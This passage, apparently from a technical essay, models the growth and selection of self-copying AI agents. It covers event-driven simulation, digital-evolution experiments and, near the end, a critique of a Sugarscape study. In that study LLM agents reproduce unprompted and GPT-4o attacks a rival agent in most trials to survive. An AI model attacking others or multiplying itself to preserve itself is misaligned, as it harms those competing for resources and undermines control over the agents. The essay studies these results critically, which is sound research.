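Harris makes all agents reproduce at the same time, and so do Lo and Zhao. Suppose two lines each start with one agent, and the first quadruples every three days while the second doubles every day. The first line grows faster per generation, because its lineage exponent is 4 and the second's is 2. But by day three the first line has 4 agents and the second has 8. After 30 days the first has about a million agents and the second about a billion.

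If every generation in a line takes *T* days, the line's growth rate per day is the logarithm of its lineage exponent divided by *T*. The two lines here grow at 0.46 and 0.69. This formula does not apply when some designs take an hour and others take a month, because the quick designs compound more often.

Lo and Zhao allow for time in one respect, pointing out that extra variants lengthen a generation if the agent tests them one after another, but need not if it tests them in parallel. Suppose a round of learning takes a day and each variant adds another day. Reaching 1 per cent of the initial regret then takes 22 days without search, about 12 with one variant, 25 with five and 43 with ten. A population that adapted by selection alone could get there sooner than any of these if its generations lasted an hour, taking 145 hours, or about six days.

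A continuous-time version of Harris's model would need separate rates for copying, loss and design. If *yₙ* is now the number of running agents with program *n*, the simplest form is

d*yₙ*/d*t* = (*bₙ* − μ*ₙ*)*yₙ* + Σ *vₘQₙₘyₘ*,

where *bₙ* is the rate at which each agent makes exact copies, μ*ₙ* is its hazard and *vₘ* is the rate at which an agent with program *m* completes new designs. The long-run value of ln *Z*(*t*)/*t*, where *Z*(*t*) is the size of the lineage after *t* days, replaces the lineage exponent.

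Parents keep running in this version, which partly replaces locking. An agent that makes 0.5 exact copies a day and has a hazard of 0.1 a day founds a lineage that grows at 0.4 per day or faster, even if every successor it designs is useless. This no longer holds if designing takes machines away from copying, or if newer rivals raise the old program's hazard.

Design also takes time. If each design by program *m* takes *T* days, the designs that finish today were started *T* days ago by agents that have survived since. The term *vₘQₙₘyₘ*(*t*) then becomes *vₘQₙₘ*e^(−μ*ₘT*)*yₘ*(*t* − *T*). Any training a successor needs adds a further delay, and the model needs a separate state for stored agents. If crowding or the mix of rivals affects any of these rates, the modeller has to recalculate them as the population changes, and a lineage no longer has a fixed exponent.

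Harris acknowledges that the programs in his model can't adjust how they design successors in response to the current population or people's behaviour, and that the model leaves out communication between AIs, coalitions and strategic interaction. Real agents already do some of this, as the 10,000 that shared findings on a mathematical problem did.

The tree also rules out merging and the reuse of code from other lines. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) describes self-improving coding agents that use "cross-lineage hybridization", so an agent can draw on more than one line of descent. In Harris's model, a line whose exponent is below that of the first program eventually loses its entire share of the population. With hybridisation, a program from such a line could pass useful code to a more successful one before its line died out.

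## Agent-based simulation: following every copy, change and loss

The matrix in the previous sections describes the average behaviour of a large population. It is of little use for a population of 20, and it needs a row for every state. An agent-based model instead keeps a separate record for each agent and changes the records one event at a time. A record can hold anything, such as an agent's savings, its last hundred jobs or both parents of a merged model. However, each run produces only one possible history.

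In this section, fitness means a type's growth rate, which the modeller measures from the results instead of supplying in advance.

### One event at a time

Suppose a population has three small agents, two large ones and one in storage, with the same rates as the earlier model with storage and switching. All three small agents are growing first.

| Event | Rate per agent per day | Agents it can happen to | Total rate |
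|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 1 | 3 small | 3 |
| Copying | 2 | 2 large | 4 |
| Switching strategy | 0.3 | 3 small | 0.9 |
| Storage | 0.3 | 2 large | 0.6 |
| Restart | 0.3 | 1 stored | 0.3 |
| Loss | 0.2 | 5 running | 1 |

The program then works as follows:

1. Record each agent's state: its type, size, strategy, parent and starting time, and whether it is running or stored.
2. Calculate the rate of every possible event and add them up. Here the total *R* is 9.8 per day.
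3. Draw a random number *u* between 0 and 1, and move the clock forward by −ln(*u*)/*R*. The wait averages 1/*R*, or about two and a half hours.
4. Choose the event, giving each a probability equal to its rate divided by *R*. The next event is a copy with probability 4/9.8, or 41 per cent.
5. Carry out the event. A copy adds a small agent with its own record.
6. Go back to step 2, unless time has run out or no agents remain.

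Programmers call this the Gillespie algorithm. *Gillespie algorithms for stochastic multiagent dynamics in populations and networks* (2021) explains that it is exact when events follow independent Poisson processes, which means the chance of an event in the next instant depends only on the present state.

### Fixed time steps and artificial generations

A simpler program updates every agent in fixed time steps, such as one day. If agents make one copy a day and have a hazard of 0.1, their numbers should multiply by e^0.9, or 2.46, each day. With one-day steps they multiply by only 1.9, because a copy made during one step can't make copies of its own until the next, which reintroduces generations that the agents don't have. One-hour steps nearly remove the error, giving a growth rate of 0.88 per day instead of 0.9.

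Long steps can also change which type wins. Suppose one type copies at a rate of 3 per day with a hazard of 1.5, and another copies at 1.4 with a hazard of 0.1. The first should grow faster, at 1.5 per day compared with 1.3. But suppose the program uses one-day steps and lets each surviving agent make at most one copy per step. Only 22 per cent of the first type's agents survive each step, and one copy each can't replace the rest. The first type then shrinks by 56 per cent a day while the second grows by 59 per cent.

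Some populations do have generations, and a good model lets them form on their own. Strand, Huse and Giske simulated Müller's pearlside, a small fish from Norwegian fjords, in *Artificial Evolution of Life History and Behavior* (2002). Each fish inherited rules for its depth, its use of spare energy and the months in which it spawned. After 500 simulated years in a constant environment, the population had almost separate age groups. When the survival of young fish varied at random, spawning spread over the whole season and the age groups blurred. Both versions used the same time steps, so the difference came from the environment. But fish could spawn only once a month, so the model can't show whether finer timing would have evolved.

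### Rates that change between events

Step 3 assumes that every rate stays constant until the next event. The assumption fails if an agent's hazard falls as it earns or its copying rate rises as it sets itself up.

The usual remedy is thinning. *Analytical and numerical treatment of continuous ageing in the voter model* (2022) describes a version that adds a "null event", which changes nothing and keeps the total rate constant. The program uses an upper limit for each rate when it draws the next event. It then calculates the true rate at that moment and carries out the event with a probability equal to the true rate divided by the limit. Suppose an agent's copying rate rises steadily from zero to 1 per day during its first day, and the limit is 1 per day. If the program draws a copy when the agent is six hours old, it should carry out the copy 25 per cent of the time and otherwise only advance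 the clock.

*Stochastic and deterministic models for age-structured populations with genetically variable traits* (2008) handles age-dependent births and deaths in much the same way. If the limit is too high, the program only wastes time. At ten times the true rate, for example, nine draws in ten do nothing. Setting the limit too low is worse, because the program then omits events without warning.

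The program can keep a calendar of events that happen at fixed times, such as a nightly update or the end of a set-up period that always takes a day. If a calendar event comes before the next random one, the program carries it out and draws a new waiting time from that moment. Discarding the old waiting time does no harm because, at a constant rate, the time already waited doesn't change how much longer the next random event is likely to take. A shared failure is also a single event, but it removes every agent on the affected machines.

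### Checking the program

A program can contain a mistake and still produce plausible curves, so the modeller should first run cases with known answers. One such case is the earlier two-state model, in which the population grows at 0.8 per day. A population of 1,000 small and 1,000 large agents should grow to about 109,000 in five days, give or take a few per cent.

A single founder tests whether the program handles chance correctly. Let agents copy at rate 1 with a hazard of 0.1, and let *q* be the probability that a founder's whole line eventually dies out. The founder's first event is a loss with probability 0.1/1.1 and a copy with probability 1/1.1. After a copy there are two agents, and both of their lines must die out, so

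*q* = (0.1 + *q*²)/1.1.

The solutions are 1 and 0.1, and the smaller one is the chance that a line dies out, because the type tends to grow. In 1,000 runs, about 100 lines should die out, and a count below 80 or above 120 would suggest a mistake. The program can stop a run once the line has ten agents, because the chance that all ten agents' lines die out is one in ten billion. The same reasoning gives a second test for the two-state model, where 27 per cent of lines should die out if the founder is small and 12 per cent if it is large.

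These extinctions also affect averages. After ten days, a founder with a copying rate of 1 and a hazard of 0.1 has about 8,100 descendants on average, counting itself if it survives. Leaving out the extinct lines would raise that average to about 9,000. Even among surviving lines, a tenth have fewer than about 950 agents, because a slow first day delays all later growth.

Another test is to give two types different names but identical rates. Each should win about half the runs. If the type listed first wins more often, the program may be offering free machines to agents in the order of its list.

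### How many runs are enough?

Simulation can also drop the earlier assumption that a newcomer is too rare to affect the population it enters. The type whose small agents copy at 0.6 per day had only a 4 per cent chance of founding a lasting lineage from one small agent in a very large population. If that agent instead joins 19 established ones, and operators delete an agent at random whenever a copy takes the total above 20, a rough calculation gives it about a 6 per cent chance of taking over the population. Even a small newcomer with no advantage would have about a 3 per cent chance.

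A hundred runs of each case would produce about six takeovers in one and three in the other, and chance could easily reverse that order. A few thousand runs of each would make the difference clear. The number of runs should depend on the size of the difference under study, and the modeller should report how much the results vary as well as their average.

More runs don't help if the conclusion depends on a doubtful setting. A sensitivity test changes the settings one at a time, then several together, to check whether the conclusion holds. It should also change the rules. In the section on timing, replacing random deletion with refused copies changes whether the early or the late agents win, which no change in the deletion rate could do.

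### Selection hidden in the rules for removal

A program that keeps a population at a fixed size needs a rule for choosing which agent to remove, and that rule can unintentionally favour one type. Deleting the oldest agent imposes a lifespan, while deleting the agent with the fewest machines rewards growth. Only random deletion gives every agent the same chance of removal, but it still favours types that copy early over types that wait.

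*Efficient Simulations of Individual Based Models for Adaptive Dynamics* (2016) uses a modified algorithm that magnifies small differences in death rate. As a shortcut, it always removes the individual with the highest death rate when a death is due. Suppose half of all agents have a hazard of 0.10 and half have 0.11. Under the exact algorithm, the first death would come from the second group 52 per cent of the time. Under the shortcut, every death would come from that group until none of its members were left, because chance would no longer affect which group lost an agent.

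In a subtler case, Strand and colleagues' fish model raised predation whenever the population exceeded 1,500 and lowered it when the fish were close to extinction. A fish's risk from predators is proportional to its length, so each increase in predation adds twice as much risk for a fish that is twice as long. That may be reasonable for fish, but an operator who cleared space by deleting large files first would also select for small agents.

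Readers can spot such effects only if the modeller describes every rule. In 2006, ecologists led by Volker Grimm published a standard format for this called ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details). The overview gives the model's purpose, the agents and their states, and the order of events. The design concepts include what agents can sense, where chance enters, and which results emerge from the rules instead of being built in. The details give the starting conditions, any outside data and each rule in full. For digital agents, the modeller should also state which notes and savings a copy inherits, how the program chooses agents to delete, and whether stored agents age.

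### Tierra and Avida

Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, began with a hand-written program that copied itself. That program's descendants took turns on a simulated processor. When the shared memory was nearly full, a routine called the reaper deleted programs from the top of a queue. New programs joined at the bottom, and a program that made errors moved up. Because the queue limited how long programs lived, Tierra couldn't show how selection acts on agents that nobody deletes.

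Avida, which followed a few years later, gives each program its own memory and a place on a grid. A new copy kills and replaces another program, often a neighbour. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* that Avida also gives extra processor time to programs that solve set tasks, which lets them run its built-in copy instruction sooner. Their own experiments have no built-in way to reproduce and no ancestor that can copy itself.

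### Programs that evolve their own way of copying

Cicala and colleagues filled a grid with 524,288 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of code for the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. They divided the grid into 32 niches and gave each niche a polynomial for its programs to calculate.

In each round, every program has a 1 in 64 chance that one of its bytes changes at random. The system then pairs programs, usually with a neighbour but 5 per cent of the time with a program from anywhere on the grid. The first program in each pair takes a test on three inputs. If it fails, the pair interacts with probability 0.3. If it passes, the probability is between 0.7 and 1, depending on how quickly it finished. In an interaction, the computer joins the two programs into 64 bytes, runs the result for up to 512 instructions and splits it back into two halves. A program multiplies only if its own instructions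 write its bytes over its partner's.

Over a million rounds, self-copying programs appeared and took over. The first successful kind, called Load–Push, filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions. As it spread, the number of solved tasks fell, because it overwrote programs that could calculate and had no room to calculate anything itself. It was then replaced by a second kind that used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, and needed only four bytes to copy itself. The number of solved tasks recovered and kept rising.

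LDIR programs won even without the tasks, probably because they withstand mutation better. In the four-byte version, seven out of eight random changes miss the copying code. But the tasks made the takeover much faster. Every pair interacted in the runs without tasks, so fewer interactions can't explain why the takeover was slower there.

When the researchers disabled LDIR and two related instructions, a more complicated copying loop evolved instead. It reliably took over when there were tasks, but without them it hadn't fully taken over after ten million rounds.

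The earlier models take each type's copying rate as given. In this experiment, the method of copying evolved, and the code for copying competed with the code for useful work for space in the same 32 bytes. A replicator equation that listed only Load–Push programs could not have represented the most important change.

Evolving a method of copying didn't make the programs better at the tasks, however. In a control experiment where the computer copied programs automatically, the population solved more of the harder tasks. Results also depended strongly on how often programs met partners from elsewhere on the grid. With no such meetings, programs in the niches solved only the simplest class of polynomial. A rate of 5 per cent worked better than zero or 50 per cent.

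The experiment still has rounds and a fixed number of programs. A program dies only when another overwrites it, and none can grow or go into storage. The experiment therefore tests how copying evolves, but not how selection acts on agents that can grow or be stored.

### When copying costs energy

*Tapes Together Strong* also starts with random Z80 programs, 16,384 of them, but each instruction a program runs uses one unit of energy. Each program receives 24 units per round and can store up to 255. Both programs in a pair run at once, and the one with more energy is more likely to run the next instruction. A program with 150 units would run it 75 per cent of the time against a partner with 50.

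Programs can also steal. The thief gains 80 per cent of the energy that its partner loses, and the rest disappears. An efficient program uses about 11 units to copy itself, so it should finish a round 13 units better off if neither partner steals. If one program steals 16 units, it gains 25.8 overall and its partner loses 3. If both steal, each gains 9.8. A program always does better by stealing, as a player does by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the replicator equation would predict that thieves take over.

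Stealing stayed rare in the main experiments, even when the programs met at random and couldn't remember earlier partners. One proposed reason is starvation. If a thief steals once for each of the 11 bytes it writes, and each theft is larger than about 17 units, the pair's combined 48 units run out before the thief has finished copying itself. Consistent with this, stealing fell sharply in runs without mutation when the researchers raised the size of a theft from 16 units to 32.

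But starvation can't be the whole explanation. In a wider test where stealing was easier to evolve, thieves made up an average of 31 per cent of programs when a theft took 16 units, 8 per cent at 24 units and 30 per cent at 64. Changing the share of stolen energy that reached the thief from 25 to 95 per cent made little difference.

The researchers therefore tested the timing of reproduction in a much simpler model. Each of its 1,000 agents either always cooperates or always defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma and keeps the energy it earns. When two agents meet, one adopts the other's strategy, and the agent with more energy is more likely to be copied.

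| Order of events when two agents meet | Which strategy takes over |
|---|---|
| Play, compare energy, copy | Defection |
| Compare energy, play, copy | Cooperation |
| Compare energy, copy, play | Cooperation |

Suppose a cooperator and a defector each have 10 units of energy. If they compare energy before playing, each has an even chance of copying itself. If they play first, the cooperator falls to 8 units and the defector rises to 13.5, which gives the defector a 63 per cent chance. When agents inherited the order of events, cooperation took over unless mutual defection produced a net gain of energy, and even then many cooperators remained.

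So swapping the order of two lines of code can reverse a simulation's result. An event-driven program has no fixed order, but its rates can have the same effect. If an agent's copying rate depends on its current energy, a theft raises the thief's rate immediately, as in the first row.

The rule for which program is charged also affected what evolved. The main version charges the program that runs an instruction. A variant without stealing instead charged the program whose memory the instruction used, and some programs then evolved to copy themselves in ways that left their partner to be charged. A data centre that billed agents for work that others did on their files might encourage similar behaviour.

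In the main experiments, a program counts as cooperative if it doesn't steal, even though it still reproduces by destroying its partner's code.

### Language-model agents that reproduce without instruction

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* uses language models as agents instead of evolving agents from random code. The study places them in a version of Sugarscape, a simulated landscape from the 1990s in which agents gather a resource. The grid is 30 by 30 squares. Moving uses two units of energy and staying still uses one, a food source provides 50, and producing an offspring uses 150. An agent that runs out of energy dies.

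In the experiment on uninstructed reproduction described earlier, food was plentiful. The number of agents grew exponentially over 200 steps, and few died. Most reproduced soon after they reached 150 units.

The study also compared each agent's average energy when it reproduced with the variance of that energy. The variance rose roughly as the average to the power 1.8, so doubling the average multiplied the variance by about 3.5. Ecologists call this relationship Taylor's law and find it in many animal populations, but it doesn't require anything biological. If agents had the same pattern of variation on different scales, the power would be 2. The simulation's rules also contribute to the relationship, because no agent can reproduce with less than 150 units. An agent with an average close to 150 must nearly always have reproduced near that limit, while the energy of an agent with a high average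 can vary much more.

The absence of an instruction to reproduce is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the system prompt tells agents that they can reproduce, how much energy it takes and that they will die without energy. An example from a related experiment lists reproduction as one of six possible actions and shows the agent its age, parent and descendants. Even an agent that chose among the six at random would reproduce fairly often once it had enough energy. The study compares the agents' movements with a random walk but reports no random baseline for reproduction.

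Other experiments tested how agents behaved when their survival was at risk. Two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and two Gemini models did so in half. The other five models never attacked, and one of these, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials.

Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" reduced GPT-4o's attacks from 83 to 17 per cent. The study suggests that the original attacks may reflect genuine survival instincts. It is at least as plausible that the model was following the kind of story the prompt suggested, since one sentence changed its behaviour. The percentages are consistent with only six trials per condition, with five attacks in one and one in the other. A difference that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time if the sentence had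 no effect.

In another test, agents were instructed to cross deadly poison to reach a treasure. Four of the eight models followed the instruction in only a third of trials, although three of those four always did so when the path was safe. But an agent pursuing only the task might also hesitate, because it can't collect the treasure if it dies.

The study points to the influence of training text. An experiment could help distinguish imitation of that text from a separate drive to survive. It could keep the rules the same but call energy "points", death "leaving" and reproduction "option F" in the prompt. If reproduction fell to the level of random choice, the familiar words had probably been causing the agents to reproduce. If it didn't, the experimenters could make option F useless and see whether agents still chose it.

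Even a real drive to reproduce wouldn't show that selection had produced it. The table separates the studies by what a copy inherits.

| Study | What passes to a copy | Does selection act on inherited differences? |
|---|---|---|
| Strand and colleagues | Rules for depth, energy use and spawning | Yes |
| Cicala and colleagues | The program, including its copying code | Yes |
| *Tapes Together Strong*, Z80 experiments | The program, including any code for stealing | Yes |
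| The earlier simulation of 512 users | A model and an attitude, through imitation | Among set-ups, but nobody is born or dies |
| *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* | The same model and system prompt for every agent | Not tested |

The Sugarscape agents may have waited different lengths of time to reproduce because of chance and the food around them. Experimenters could test whether waiting time was heritable by comparing parents with their offspring. They could also program some founders to reproduce at 150 units and others at 450, and have every descendant inherit its founder's threshold. The 150-unit type should spread faster while food is plentiful, but the 450-unit type might last longer if food sometimes disappeared for long periods. Repeated runs would show how frequent the shortages must be for waiting to be an advantage.
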